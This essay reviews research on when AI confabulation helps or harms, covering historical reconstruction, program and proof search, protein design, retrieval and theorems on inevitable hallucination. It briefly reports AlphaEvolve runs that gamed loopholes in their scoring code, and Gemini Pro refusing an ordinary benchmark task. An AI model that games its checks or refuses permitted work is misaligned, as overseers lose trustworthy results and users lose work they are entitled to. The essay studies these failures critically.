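A good score on the hidden-event test may not carry over to real gaps, either. The test uses only events that somebody recorded and preserved, but people often left events out of the record for a reason. If a school board recorded appointments but not protests, the surviving timelines would contain plenty of appointments, and a model could do well on the test by proposing more. Chambers found in *Behind the Scenes of an Evolving Event Cloze Test* that earlier versions of the test were biased towards common events. Sui and colleagues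 use a different scoring method, but a model that guesses what usually happens in similar lives may still have an advantage, even though Hartman was looking for what the usual story leaves out.

### Could reconstruction compound the harm?

A plausible invention can make an omission from the historical record harder to discover. If the sentence about the larger school ended up on a museum label, visitors would believe that Coles left Georgia for a better job. Her protest is already missing from the record, and nobody would have a reason to look for it because the label would seem to explain why she left.

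Klein, Martin and colleagues (2025) state the general objection in *Provocations from the Humanities for Generative AI Research*: "we should not replace the real with the fabricated". They would rather mark what is missing. One of them, Jessica Marie Johnson, has proposed using the "null value", the database term for an empty field, to hold a place for people whose stories cannot be recovered. Klein and colleagues also warn that generating new scenes of historical violence raises questions about the complicity of whoever generates them. Hartman has the same worry about her own writing, and concedes that her account of Venus repeats some of the violence it opposes.

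Klein and colleagues are not responding to critical confabulation in particular. But Sui and colleagues cite earlier work by both Klein and Johnson as evidence that critical fabulation and computing are compatible, so the disagreement is about whether a gap should be filled at all, not simply about whether to accept computers in the humanities. *Generative AI and the Work of History* (2025), an essay on historical research, doubts that a model can do what historians do with silences, because a model needs material to work with before it can answer.

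Sui and colleagues also worry about compounding the harm. They propose that the model should offer several possibilities instead of asserting one truth, and that surviving evidence should limit what it proposes. They also want a provenance record to accompany the result and human scholars to stay in charge. This would be a reasonable way to work, but their experiments test very little of it, and they leave provenance tracking and ethical safeguards to future work.

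The surviving events also constrain the model only loosely, because it sees them but the scoring never checks whether its proposal contradicts them. The prompt used for the 59.7% result includes an instruction to "commit confidently to bold, creative inference" when evidence is sparse. All the prompts call for one sentence, and the basic instruction forbids further commentary, which leaves little room to present a proposal as only a possibility, as Hartman does with "might have". Requesting three possibilities, each with the events that support it and a statement of what remains unknown, would be closer to her method and easy to test.

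*TimeCapsule* (Grigorian and Yaghoobian, 2026) provides limited evidence that experts can misjudge a historical text's authenticity when they rely on its style. Grigorian and Yaghoobian trained a model only on texts from 1800 to 1875 and showed two literature scholars ten of its passages mixed with ten genuine ones. One scholar spotted every generated passage, while the other accepted 40% of them as authentic. Both did badly on the genuine passages, labeling them machine-made in 45% of their combined judgments. One rejected a passage by Dickens because "brick-and-mortar" sounded like a phrase from the 1990s. Two people are too few to estimate an error rate, and spotting machine-generated prose is a different task from judging whether an event happened. Still, the results suggest that scholars should not accept a reconstruction just because it sounds right.

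A historian can look for more documents. The two proposals about Coles suggest checking the payroll of the Chicago schools and the minutes of the Georgia school board. If the minutes record her resignation, the historian can use them as evidence and discard both proposals. Software can help with this search without inventing anything. For example, *AI Historian* (2026) describes a system that gathers dated clues about a person from scattered passages and records the source of each. When a proposal only guides the search, a wrong one mostly wastes the historian's time. But this approach only works if a relevant document survives, and for Venus there may be none.

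## When has invented output led to discoveries or better results?

The clearest successes come from systems in which a computer program, proof checker or laboratory test could rule out bad inventions by a model or network. Researchers have also reported gains without such a check, but those gains are less certain, and some have simpler explanations.

The table lists six kinds of case that supporters of useful hallucination can cite, ordered from the strongest check to the weakest. Only the molecule descriptions are clearly confabulations in the sense used here.

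| Case | The invention | What could reject a bad one | Is it confabulation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program and proof search | Programs, constructions, proofs | An exact test on a computer | Rarely; most candidates make no claim of fact |
| Protein design | Amino acid sequences | Laboratory measurement | No; there is no language model and no claim |
| Summaries | Details missing from the source article | A trained detector | Not if the details are true |
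| Document search | A passage that answers the question | Nothing, but a real document replaces it | Not while nobody reads it as fact |
| Drug discovery | Descriptions of molecules | Nothing | Yes |
| Null-shot prompting | A set of examples that does not exist | Nothing | Unclear; the user makes the false claim |

### Programs and proofs

FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system, searches for programs that solve a mathematical problem. Romera-Paredes and colleagues described it in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (2023). A language model reads some of the best programs so far and writes a new one. The evaluator, which is ordinary software, runs the new program. It discards the program if it crashes or returns something invalid, and scores it otherwise. Good programs go into a database that supplies the next prompt.

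The best-known result concerns cap sets, which generalise the card game SET. Each point has several coordinates that can be 0, 1 or 2, and the aim is to collect as many points as possible without any three forming a line. In eight dimensions the largest known collection had 496 points, and FunSearch found one with 512. This is easy to verify because any two points have exactly one third point that completes their line, so a computer can go through all 130,816 pairs and check that the third point is not in the collection. The check proves that the collection is valid, but not that 512 is the maximum.

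FunSearch uses a language model from 2023. Its developers described confabulation as an obstacle to using such models in science, and they added the evaluator to remove confabulations.

DeepMind released a successor system, AlphaEvolve, in May 2025. Novikov and colleagues tried it on more than 50 open problems and reported that it matched the best known result in about 75% of them and improved on it in about 20%. One improvement was a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications, one fewer than applying Strassen's 1969 method twice.

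The scoring code has to test exactly what the researchers want. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues ran AlphaEvolve on 67 problems for *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), and in some runs it exploited loopholes instead of solving the problem. For example, if the scoring code tested a condition only at selected points, the search could produce an object that met the condition at those points but violated it elsewhere.

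A formal proof checker such as Lean leaves less room for this. A proof written for Lean spells out every step, and a small core program accepts it only if each step follows from the axioms and earlier results. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, along with a version for Lean. The conjecture concerns how closely efficient programs can approximate the answers to many optimisation problems. Scott Aaronson's blog post *The Mathocalypse* (2026) reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, considers the proof's construction completely new. Mathematicians still have to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the conjecture, but they can do so without following the proof.

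A draft proof can contain a confabulation, such as a false lemma stated as confidently as the true ones. The proof checker Lean rejects the draft, so the false lemma is never presented as a proven result.

### How good does the checker have to be?

Suppose a model produces 100,000 candidates, of which 1,000 (1%) are good, and a checker passes 950 (95%) of the good ones. The outcome then depends heavily on how many of the 99,000 bad ones also pass.

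| Share of bad candidates that pass | Bad candidates accepted | Share of accepted candidates that are good |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4,950 | 16% |
| 0.1% | 99 | 91% |
| 0 | 0 | 100% |

In general, suppose a share *p* of the candidates is good, and the checker passes good ones at rate *t* and bad ones at rate *f*. Then the share of accepted candidates that are good is

*pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

The same formula is easier to read as odds. The odds that an accepted candidate is good equal the odds before checking, *p*/(1 − *p*), multiplied by *t*/*f*. In the illustration, the starting odds are 1 to 99. For 90% of accepted candidates to be good (odds of 9 to 1), the checker must accept good candidates at 891 times the rate of bad ones. A better generator also helps. If 10% of candidates were good instead of 1%, even the checker that accepts 5% of bad ones would give a set that is 68% good.

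So a system can usefully invent freely when *t*/*f* is large enough to make up for the rarity of good candidates and each check takes little time and effort. In the illustration, the system runs about 105 checks for each good candidate it accepts. This takes little time if each check is a program that runs in a second, but a great deal if each is an experiment that takes a month.

The formula holds *f* fixed, which is too optimistic for a loop that keeps changing candidates until one passes. Such a loop tends to find the bad candidates that the checker is worst at catching, as some of the AlphaEvolve runs did. Some uses have no checker, such as filling a gap in an archive when no other record survives.

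### Proteins that a network "hallucinated"

Protein designers use "hallucination" to mean a procedure that involves no statements of fact. According to the review *Possibilities of Using De Novo Design for Generating Diverse Functional Food Enzymes*, the inspiration was Google's DeepDream, a program that altered images to strengthen whatever patterns a network detected in them. Anishchenko and colleagues introduced the protein version in 2020 and published it in *Nature* in 2021 as *De novo protein design by deep network hallucination*.

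A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. The neural network trRosetta takes the sequence of a chain and predicts how far apart each pair of amino acids will end up. For a random sequence the prediction is a blur, because a random chain seldom folds into anything definite. The procedure sharpens the blur:

1. Start with a random sequence.
2. Change an amino acid at random.
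3. Run trRosetta on the new sequence and measure how far its predicted distances stand out from a generic background.
4. Keep the change if the prediction became sharper. If it became blurrier, usually undo the change, but occasionally keep it so that the search does not get stuck.
5. Go back to step 2, and repeat many thousands of times.

Up to this point, only the network scores the sequences, and the search optimizes for that score. *De novo design of high-affinity binders of bioactive helical peptides*, which used the same approach, warns that it can generate adversarial sequences, which score well without being good proteins.

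To check the designs independently, Anishchenko and colleagues had bacteria produce 129 of them in the laboratory. Of these, 27 yielded well-behaved proteins whose circular dichroism spectra, a rough measure of how much of a protein is coiled or pleated, agreed with the predictions. The researchers determined detailed structures for three, and all three closely matched the predictions. The food enzyme review gives 62 out of 129, but that appears to include every design that dissolved. It also reports that the proteins were very stable, with an average melting temperature above 70 °C.

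About 21% of all 129 designs passed the laboratory tests, so the network's confidence alone was a poor guide to whether a design would work. However, some designs may have failed because the bacteria could not make them rather than because the predicted shape was wrong.

Other groups and later projects have repeated the success. Wicky, Milles and colleagues (2022), in *Hallucinating symmetric protein assemblies*, designed proteins that join into rings and other symmetrical groups. Seven crystal structures differed from the designs by a median of 0.6 ångströms, less than the width of an atom, and electron microscopy confirmed three giant rings. *De novo design of luciferases using deep learning* adapted the loop to make enzymes that produce light, starting from 2,000 natural proteins instead of random sequences. BindCraft, which Pacesa and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2025, uses a similar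 search with the newer network AlphaFold2 to design proteins that attach to a chosen target. Between 10% and 100% of its designs worked, depending on the target.

In *Hallucination of closed repeat proteins containing central pockets*, 21,021 of roughly 28,000 designs (about 75%) passed computational filters for folding, compared with 0.39% for an older method on a simpler problem. A high pass rate is hard to interpret by itself because it includes both good and bad designs, and only experiments can separate them.

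### True details that the source does not contain

A summary can add a correct detail that its source article never mentions. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020) gives the example of an article about a London mayoral election that does not state the year. A model's summary and one written by a person both added the correct year, 2016.

Like the FaithDial annotators, summarisation researchers often use "hallucination" for content that the source does not support, even when it is true. In *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021) found that much of this content in summaries of the time was true and could give readers useful background.

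It is hard to tell a true addition from a false one. Cao and colleagues built a detector that compares two probabilities for each named entity in a summary. One comes from a general language model without specific training for the task, and the other from a model fine-tuned for it. They report that the detector did far better than two rival methods and agreed closely with human judgments. They then used it as a reward in training a summariser, whose summaries became more factual without copying more from the source.

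The detector is a much weaker check than Lean or a crystal structure. It relies on language models' probabilities and does not look anything up, so it may make similar mistakes to the summariser. If both were trained on text that misdated an election, the detector could accept the wrong year. A newspaper that wanted the year in its summaries would do better to check it against a list of election dates.

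### A false document that finds real ones

Invented text can also be useful if the system discards it before anyone relies on it. *Precise Zero-Shot Dense Retrieval without Relevance Labels* (Gao, Ma and colleagues, 2022) introduced a search method that does this, called HyDE (hypothetical document embeddings). Ordinary embedding search compares a question with documents, but a question may not look much like the passage that answers it. HyDE uses a language model to write a passage that would answer the question, then looks for real documents that resemble that passage.

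*Zero-Shot Dense Retrieval with Embeddings from Relevance Feedback* (2024) sets out the steps. The model writes *N* passages, an encoder turns each into an embedding, and the software averages them and fetches the closest real documents. A common version includes the question *q* in the average:

*v* = (*g*(*q*) + *g*(*d*₁) + … + *g*(*d*ₙ)) / (*N* + 1)

Here *g* is the encoder, *d*₁ to *d*ₙ are the *N* invented passages, and *v* is the embedding that the software searches with.

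For example, a user asks how often a certain drug causes nausea. The model writes a passage saying that 12% of patients in a trial felt sick, which is wrong. But the passage mentions nausea, a placebo and a daily dose, just as the real trial report does, so the search finds the report. The software deletes the passage, and the user reads the true figure in the report.

In this example, the 12% is intermediate material, so it can do harm only if it steers the search towards the wrong documents or remains in the context when a model writes the answer. If it were the final answer, the user would get a false number. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the passages may contain false details, but argue that the encoder filters these out because an embedding is too small to hold every detail.

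Yoon, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothetical Documents or Knowledge Leakage?*, confirmed that HyDE works but questioned whether invention is the reason. They tested it on three fact-checking datasets with seven language models. On FEVER, whose evidence comes from Wikipedia, GPT-4o-mini's passages raised the share of correct evidence found in the top five results from 26.8% to 37.3%. The other models produced similar gains.

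Yoon and colleagues then checked whether each passage contained a sentence that followed from the correct evidence, which would suggest that the model had already learned the answer. On FEVER, 83.5% of GPT-4o-mini's passages did. For those claims, the search found 40.0% of the evidence. For the rest, it found 23.4%, less than the 26.8% found across the whole collection by searching with the claim alone. The other two collections showed much the same pattern, with a few exceptions among the other models. On this evidence, HyDE helps mainly when the model reproduces facts it learned in training.

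However, the 26.8% covers all the claims, and those that a model knows nothing about may be harder to search for by any method. If searching with the claim alone would have found less than 23.4% of the evidence for those claims, the passages helped there too. Yoon and colleagues could settle this by reporting the claim-only search score for each group.

They also tested Query2doc, which adds an invented passage to the query and then searches by matching words. It raised the score on FEVER from 31.0% to 36.4%. Since this method has no encoder to filter out false details, relevant vocabulary probably accounts for at least part of the benefit. A passage of related words in no meaningful order would be a useful control for both methods.

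### Invented descriptions of molecules

*Can Hallucinations Help?* (Yuan, Qu and colleagues, 2025) makes the most direct claim that false statements improve scientific work. The researchers gave language models a molecule in SMILES, a notation that writes a structure as a line of text (ethanol is CCO), and asked for a description in plain English. The descriptions were often wrong about which atoms or rings the molecule contained. The researchers then put each description into a second prompt with the SMILES text and a yes-or-no question, such as whether the molecule inhibits HIV.

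These descriptions are confabulations. Like a HyDE passage, they are intermediate material, but they feed directly into an answer that nothing else supports.

Yuan and colleagues tested seven models on five collections of molecules. They scored the answers by ROC-AUC, the percent chance that a model ranks a random "yes" molecule above a random "no" molecule, so guessing scores 50. Their main example is Falcon3-Mamba-7B, a small open model. Its average score rose from 44.13 with no description to 53.69 with descriptions by GPT-4o, but only to 45.47 with accurate text from PubChem, a public chemistry database.

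However, the model's score without descriptions, 44.13, is worse than guessing. Reversing that ranking would have scored 55.87, which is better than the model did with the invented descriptions. Nobody would know to reverse it in advance, but this shows how little the model could do without descriptions.

Llama-3.1-8B gained more, rising from 41.71 to 60.07 with descriptions by GPT-3.5, but accurate text raised it to 64.08. For six of the seven models, the PubChem text produced a higher average score than any set of invented descriptions. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of accuracy, because PubChem text can include the compound's name, which might help a model recall what it had read about the drug, and is available for only 88% of the molecules. Still, Llama-3-8B averaged 61.21 with no description, higher than any of the seven models averaged with invented ones.

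Some of the test sets are very small. Clintox, which concerns drugs that failed trials because they were toxic, has 148 molecules, of which only 11 are toxic. Chance alone would typically move a guessing model's score by about 9 points. Falcon's score on Clintox rose from 31.72 to 53.55, which accounted for almost half of its average gain.

Yuan and colleagues also collected 18,872 "beneficial hallucinations", descriptions that led Falcon to the right answer with more confidence than any of the baselines. About 85% of them misdescribed the molecule's structure. The researchers suggest that such descriptions act as implicit counterfactuals, alternative pictures of the molecule that help the model to generalise. Their figures suggest a simpler explanation. The share of beneficial descriptions below is an average over the seven models that wrote them.

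| Collection | Molecules for which "no" is correct | Descriptions counted as beneficial |
|---|---|---|
| HIV | 96% | 80% |
| Clintox | 93% | 59% |
| Tox21 | 86% | 67% |
| SIDER | 48% | 36% |
| BBBP | 16% | 19% |

Descriptions appear to help most where the answer is nearly always "no". Extra text of almost any kind may push Falcon towards "no", which would make it more confident and correct on most HIV molecules and wrong on most BBBP ones. A uniform push would not change the ranking of the molecules, so it cannot explain the rise in ROC-AUC. But the possibility of such a push weakens the count as evidence that the false chemistry caused the improvement. Yuan and colleagues also don't report how many of the unhelpful descriptions misdescribed the structure. If that share were also about 85%, this type of error would not distinguish helpful descriptions from unhelpful ones.

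A stronger experiment would pair each molecule with another molecule's description. That would keep the length, vocabulary and style of the text but break its connection to the molecule. If the scores stayed up, the gain would come from having more chemical words in the prompt. The researchers could also remove the false sentences and keep the true ones, since many descriptions contain both. They varied the model's size and temperature, but neither change shows which explanation is right.

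A false description affects a chemist who reads it differently from a classifier that processes it. *How to Detect and Defeat Molecular Mirage* (2025) treats the same kind of output as a cause of errors in drug design and use, and proposes a way to measure and reduce it.

### Examples that do not exist

In null-shot prompting, the false statement comes from the user. In *Large Language Models are Null-Shot Learners*, Taveekitworachai, Abdullah and Thawonmas (2024) told models to use the examples in the prompt's "Examples" section, which did not exist. They compared the results with those from the same prompt without the instruction.

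Scores improved in 30 of 48 combinations of model and test. On AQuA-RAT, a set of 254 multiple-choice maths problems, GPT-3.5 Turbo went from 109 correct answers to 146, a relative gain of 33.94%. But GPT-4 Turbo never gained more than about half a percent on any test, and lost 24% on a test of common sense. Gemini Pro lost 64% on a trivia test, which Taveekitworachai and colleagues attribute to the model refusing to continue because the examples were missing.

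The researchers suggest that models that hallucinate more can draw on imagined examples from their own training. But they also use the size of the improvement to judge how much a model hallucinates, so the argument is circular. PaLM 2 tended to answer multiple-choice questions with a single letter, so its output contained no invented examples to inspect.

The instruction might have helped by prompting some models to write out their working before answering, which often improves results in arithmetic. When Taveekitworachai and colleagues compared a step-by-step version of their instruction with "Let's think step by step", their version did better in only 12 of 48 combinations. That fits the idea that much of the original gain came from getting models to reason, though this cannot explain PaLM 2's gains on questions it answered with one letter.

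Formatting could also explain a higher score. Software extracted each answer by looking for patterns such as "answer is" and counted a response as unanswered if it found none. An instruction that made the model use these patterns more often would raise the score even if the model solved no more problems.

Taveekitworachai and colleagues tried shorter versions of the instruction, but all of them referred to the missing section. They did not try an instruction of similar length that made no false claim, such as one to read the question carefully and use any relevant knowledge. All the models they tested date from 2023, and there seems to be no published test on 2026 models. GPT-4 Turbo, among the most capable of those tested, gained almost nothing, so there is little reason to expect the instruction to help stronger models.

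## Would a model that never confabulated be less useful?

A model that never confabulated would answer fewer questions, but there is little evidence that it would write worse stories or produce fewer good ideas. Sui and colleagues suspect that errors and storytelling come from the same tendency. If so, removing one could weaken the other. Several theorems seem to support the stronger claim that a model cannot produce anything new without also producing falsehoods, but they rest on assumptions that a chatbot does not have to meet, and most of them leave out the option of answering "I don't know".

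### Facts that appear only once

Some facts are arbitrary, such as what a stranger had for lunch last Tuesday, and can't be worked out from rules the way arithmetic shows that 572 is less than 120,523. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, prove a lower limit on how often certain models invent arbitrary facts.

The limit applies to calibrated models. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which they forecast a 30% chance of rain. Kalai and Vempala extend this to statements. A model is calibrated if, for every probability *z*, the statements it produces with probability *z* also have an average frequency of *z* in the text it learned to imitate.

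Suppose a model trains on ten true posts about lunches. One lunch appears in four posts, another in three, and three more in one post each. A rule from Alan Turing estimates the chance that the next post will describe a new lunch as the share of posts whose lunch appeared only once, here 3 in 10. (Ten posts are too few for a reliable estimate, but the rule becomes accurate with more data.) A calibrated model therefore has to assign roughly 30% of its probability to lunches that weren't in its training data. It can't distinguish the ones that took place from the countless other possible lunches, so nearly all of that 30% goes to lunches that never happened.

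With at least 99% probability, the simplest version of the theorem gives

hallucination rate ≥ *m* − *c* − 300*r* − 7/√*n*

Here *m* is the share of training facts that appear once, *c* is the model's miscalibration, *r* is the number of true statements divided by the number of plausible false ones, and *n* is the number of training documents. With a million posts, half of them about lunches mentioned only once, and a negligible *r*, a perfectly calibrated model would invent at least 49% of the lunches it described. If the miscalibration were 0.3, this minimum would drop to 19%.

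This version is useless for birthdays, because each true date has only 364 false alternatives and 300/364 is already 0.82. Kalai and colleagues later proved a tighter version that also covers questions and "I don't know" answers. If 20% of the birthdays in a hundred million training examples appear exactly once, their formula implies that a calibrated model has an error rate of at least 18%.

Kalai and Vempala warn against concluding that hallucination is inevitable. They find no statistical reason for a model to get arithmetic wrong or to invent the kinds of facts that its training text repeats. Titles of books and articles usually appear many times, so the theorem does not explain false references like the ones Emsley received, though limited model capacity might.

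A model can also give up calibration, which here only means matching the frequencies in the training text, to reduce confabulation. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (Miao and Kearns, 2025) describes an intervention that reduced hallucination by deliberately miscalibrating a model, concentrating its probability on well-learned facts. People seldom stop partway through a piece of writing to say they don't know something, so a model that did so whenever it was unsure would be badly calibrated in this sense, even though it could still judge its own confidence accurately.

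### Does anything new bring error with it?

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, come closest to proving that novelty and error are inseparable. They define a model as innovating if it gives any probability to statements outside its training data. They prove that such a model also hallucinates with probability at least 1 − *K*/*U*, where *K* is the maximum number of true statements and *U* is the number of unseen ones. With 1,000 true statements and a billion unseen ones, the chance that the model doesn't hallucinate is at most one in a million.

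If the model spreads its probability over many unseen statements, most of them will be false because true ones are rare. If it puts its probability on a single unseen statement, that statement will almost certainly be false too, because the model has no way to identify a true one.

This argument works only if every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. That assumption fails when a model that has learned addition is given a new sum, because what it has learned supports one answer over the others. The framework also doesn't account for meaning. It counts a statement as a fact if the source of the training data could have produced it, so if the source is Wikipedia, a new poem is a hallucination. We can therefore conclude little from the theorem about creativity in the ordinary sense.

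Das and Srivastava also trained models that learn only which short runs of words occur together, using 2,350 customer reviews. The share of generated texts that were new closely tracked the share that judges would not accept as a review. But such models capture almost nothing about what makes a review sensible, and Das and Srivastava say it is unclear whether the pattern holds for modern language models. They add that feedback on a model's output might reduce hallucination without stopping innovation. FunSearch's evaluator provides roughly this kind of feedback.

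Another line of theory gives a more hopeful answer. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) imagined a generator that sees valid examples from an unknown language and is never told whether its own output is wrong. According to Das and Srivastava's summary, the generator may never identify the language, but it can eventually produce new strings that all belong to it.

The difficulty is covering everything valid. Suppose the "language" is the multiples of some unknown whole number, and the examples so far are 12, 24 and 36. A cautious generator can produce 48, 60, 72 and so on without ever making an error, but if the unknown number is 6, it misses 18 and 30. A bolder generator would include 18, which is wrong if the unknown number is 12. In this easy case, enough examples eventually make it possible to identify the number. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2025) study harder cases. According to Kalai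 and colleagues, that work and the earlier paper show that for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid output or fail to produce the full range of valid output.

This trade-off is real, but it only limits breadth, meaning how much of the range of valid outputs a generator can cover. The cautious generator can still produce new multiples of 12 indefinitely. Similarly, a novelist who could write endless good books would still be creative, even if they couldn't write every possible good book.

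### A proof that every model must hallucinate

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, use a method that the mathematician Georg Cantor invented to compare infinite sets. They list all models of some kind, such as those that finish within a certain time limit, and all possible questions. They then define the correct answer to question 1 as something other than model 1's answer, the correct answer to question 2 as something other than model 2's answer, and so on, so every model on the list gets at least one question wrong. A variation on the argument makes each model wrong on infinitely many questions, whatever its design or training data.

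The proof shows that for any such list there is some set of correct answers that no model on the list fully matches. It does not show that the real answers to questions about birthdays or medicine form such a set. Xu and colleagues also allow only one correct output per question and count anything else as a hallucination. Their definition is much broader than presenting a falsehood as fact, because it includes answering "I don't know" unless that is the designated answer.

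Being wrong on infinitely many questions can also matter very little. Suppose half of all questions asked are one character long, a quarter are two characters long, and so on. There are infinitely many possible questions longer than 20 characters, but together they make up only about one in a million of those asked. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) prove in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* that with enough good training data, a suitable training method and some knowledge of how long questions tend to be, the probability of hallucinating can be made as small as one likes. Their theorem and Xu's are both true, but we can't tell from either how much data would be enough for a real chatbot.

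### Why models guess

Kalai and colleagues explain errors by comparing writing statements with judging whether they are valid. In their hypothetical test, half the statements are valid and half are false ones chosen at random. The model accepts a statement if its probability of writing that statement is greater than 1 divided by the number of possible false statements.

Suppose there are 1,000 possible false statements and the model wrongly accepts 200 of them. It would write each of those with a probability above 1/1,000, so together they make up more than 20% of its output. But they are only 10% of the test, because false statements are only half of it. This is where the 2 in the general result comes from:

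error rate in writing ≥ 2 × (error rate in judging) − *v* − *c*

Here *v* is the ratio of valid statements to false ones, and *c* measures miscalibration. Writing valid statements is therefore at least as hard as telling them from false ones.

Models can judge badly for reasons other than ignorance. When asked in ten trials how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3. The model reads tokens rather than letters, which makes counting letters hard. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, spelled the word out and found one. Such errors need a better model, and removing them would not make it less imaginative.

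Kalai and colleagues consider errors inevitable only for base models, which have learned to predict text but have had no further training. They point out that a program with a database of questions and answers, a calculator and the reply "I don't know" for everything else would never hallucinate. Such a program would be poor at conversation, but it shows that a system that inevitably lacks some answers does not have to give false ones.

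Further training could teach a model to decline questions it can't answer, but common tests discourage this. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine mark answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 out of 100 questions. The first declines the remaining 40 and scores 60. The second guesses, gets four right by luck, and ranks higher with a score of 64, despite giving 36 false answers.

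### What declining costs

The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to state a confidence threshold *t* in the question and penalise mistakes accordingly. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. A model that is right with probability *p* can then expect

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

which is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*. At *t* = 0.75, a wrong answer costs 3 points. (The paper gives the penalty as 2, but its own formula gives 3.) Answering with 60% confidence scores 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 on average, so the model should decline. At 80%, it scores 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = +0.2, so it should answer.

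The drawback is that the model also withholds answers that would have been right. Kalai and colleagues do not quantify this loss, but an invented example can illustrate it. Suppose a model is asked 100 questions and accurately estimates its chance of being right as 95% on 40 of them, 80% on 20, 60% on 20 and 30% on 20.

| Threshold *t* | Questions answered | Right | Wrong | Right answers withheld |
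|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 72 | 28 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 80 | 66 | 14 | 6 |
| 0.75 | 60 | 54 | 6 | 18 |
| 0.9 | 40 | 38 | 2 | 34 |

Raising the threshold from 0 to 0.5 avoids 14 errors and loses only 6 right answers, but raising it from 0.75 to 0.9 avoids 4 errors and loses 16 right answers. A model that never confabulated would need an even higher threshold, and would be much less useful for questions where a probable answer is better than none.

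The threshold can differ between users. A doctor checking a dose could set it at 0.99, while a historian looking for leads could set it at 0 and ask for the best guess. The model can still give a 60% answer to someone who wants it, as long as it says the answer is a guess. This only works if the model's confidence matches its accuracy. If it is 95% confident in an invented birthday, most thresholds will let that answer through.

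### What happens inside the model

While a model processes text, each layer of its network produces a long list of numbers. Researchers can look for a direction, which is a pattern of changes to those numbers that goes with a certain behaviour. They can then add or subtract that direction, which is called steering, to see whether the behaviour changes.

Ardoin, Cai and Wunder (2025), in *Where Confabulation Lives*, asked Llama3-8B about real and invented things in eight categories, including proteins, airports and medical conditions. Asked for the early signs of "Neuro-Osseous Flux Disorder", which does not exist, the model listed headaches and facial pain. When the researchers steered it away from confabulation, it replied that there was no such disorder.

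Researchers extracted a steering direction from questions about celebrities and applied it to all the other categories. Stronger steering made the model invent less. Moderate steering left its answers about real things mostly intact, but extreme steering made it reject real things too. Strong steering could also make its text incoherent. So a model can invent less without losing much of what it knows, at least when the steering is moderate.

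In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) found a similar separation in Qwen3-1.7B. Steering the model along one direction made most of its confabulated answers begin like refusals, but only about a third ended as refusals, and the others went back to supplying an answer. Forcing the model to begin with refusal wording, without steering, worked just as well. Steering in the opposite direction turned most refusals into confabulations but left correct answers intact. Kazei concludes that the direction controls whether the model attempts an answer but doesn't change what it knows.

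On its own, the same model was bad at identifying questions it couldn't answer correctly. It declined 147 of Kazei's 784 questions, all about events after its training data ended. It declined none of the questions about obscure earlier facts, though it got about two-thirds of them wrong. Its refusals seem to have depended more on recent dates than on uncertainty.

Steering results need careful interpretation, because a large enough push can change a model's behaviour through a mechanism it doesn't normally use. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando and colleagues, 2024) identified internal features that respond to familiar and unfamiliar names, and found that boosting an "unknown" feature produced more refusals. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, reproduced the effect in Gemma 2 2B, but only by pushing the feature beyond the values it takes on ordinary questions. Values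 within that range hardly changed how often the model refused. The feature can therefore control refusals, but the model may not normally rely on it.

An intervention can also change the refusal rate for the wrong reason. *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration* reports that switching off 200 internal features at once clearly changed refusals, but wrong answers about known entities rose from 62% to 77% and correct ones fell from 8% to 0%.

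### When the model has the right answer and gives another

Some hallucinations occur even though the model has some knowledge of the right answer. Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, examined 18 Qwen and Llama models as they began short answers. In the nine trained to follow instructions, between 16% and 47% of wrong answers came when the model had put a probability of at least 0.2 on the opening of the right one. This share was higher in larger models.

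One of their examples concerns St Basil's Cathedral. The model split its probability between different ways of starting the name, giving 0.244 to "Saint", 0.115 to "St" and 0.131 to "C". These total 0.49, more than the 0.312 for "Mos", the start of a wrong answer. But the software picks the single most probable token, so it chose "Mos".

The headline range overstates how often models encode the correct answer, though. In about 80% of these cases, the model began with a correct token and then went wrong, as when it wrote "Adam Levine" instead of "Adam Smith". A high probability for "Adam" does not show that "Smith" was the most likely continuation. The stricter cases, in which the first token was wrong, made up only 2.9% to 10.2% of the instruction-trained models' hallucinations.

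Yeom and colleagues trace part of the problem to instruction training. In these stricter cases, the probability of the wrong first token rose from 0.31 in the smallest instruction-trained Qwen model to 0.57 in the largest, but stayed near 0.30 in base models of all sizes. If training makes models commit too firmly, different training might make them less firm, and in some cases lead them to give the right answer instead of declining, without their having to be less inventive.

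### Do fewer hallucinations mean less creativity?

The most direct experiment so far is *Does Less Hallucination Mean Less Creativity?* (Banerjee, Wangsajaya and colleagues, 2025). The researchers expected that reducing hallucination would make models less creative. They tested three methods of reducing it on models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, using programming problems and short stories with increasing numbers of constraints. They measured divergent creativity, the ability to produce varied ideas, and convergent creativity, the ability to solve a problem within its constraints.

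| Method | How it works | Effect on divergent creativity |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of Verification | The model drafts an answer, writes questions to check it, answers them and revises | Mostly up, by 2–8% in most cases and as much as 12.5% |
| DoLa | Software subtracts an earlier layer's predictions from a later layer's when choosing each token | Mostly down, usually by 0.5–3% and at worst about 8% |
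| RAG (programming only) | Software adds three passages from coding tutorials, documentation and similar sources to the context | Little consistent change, from −5% to +3% |

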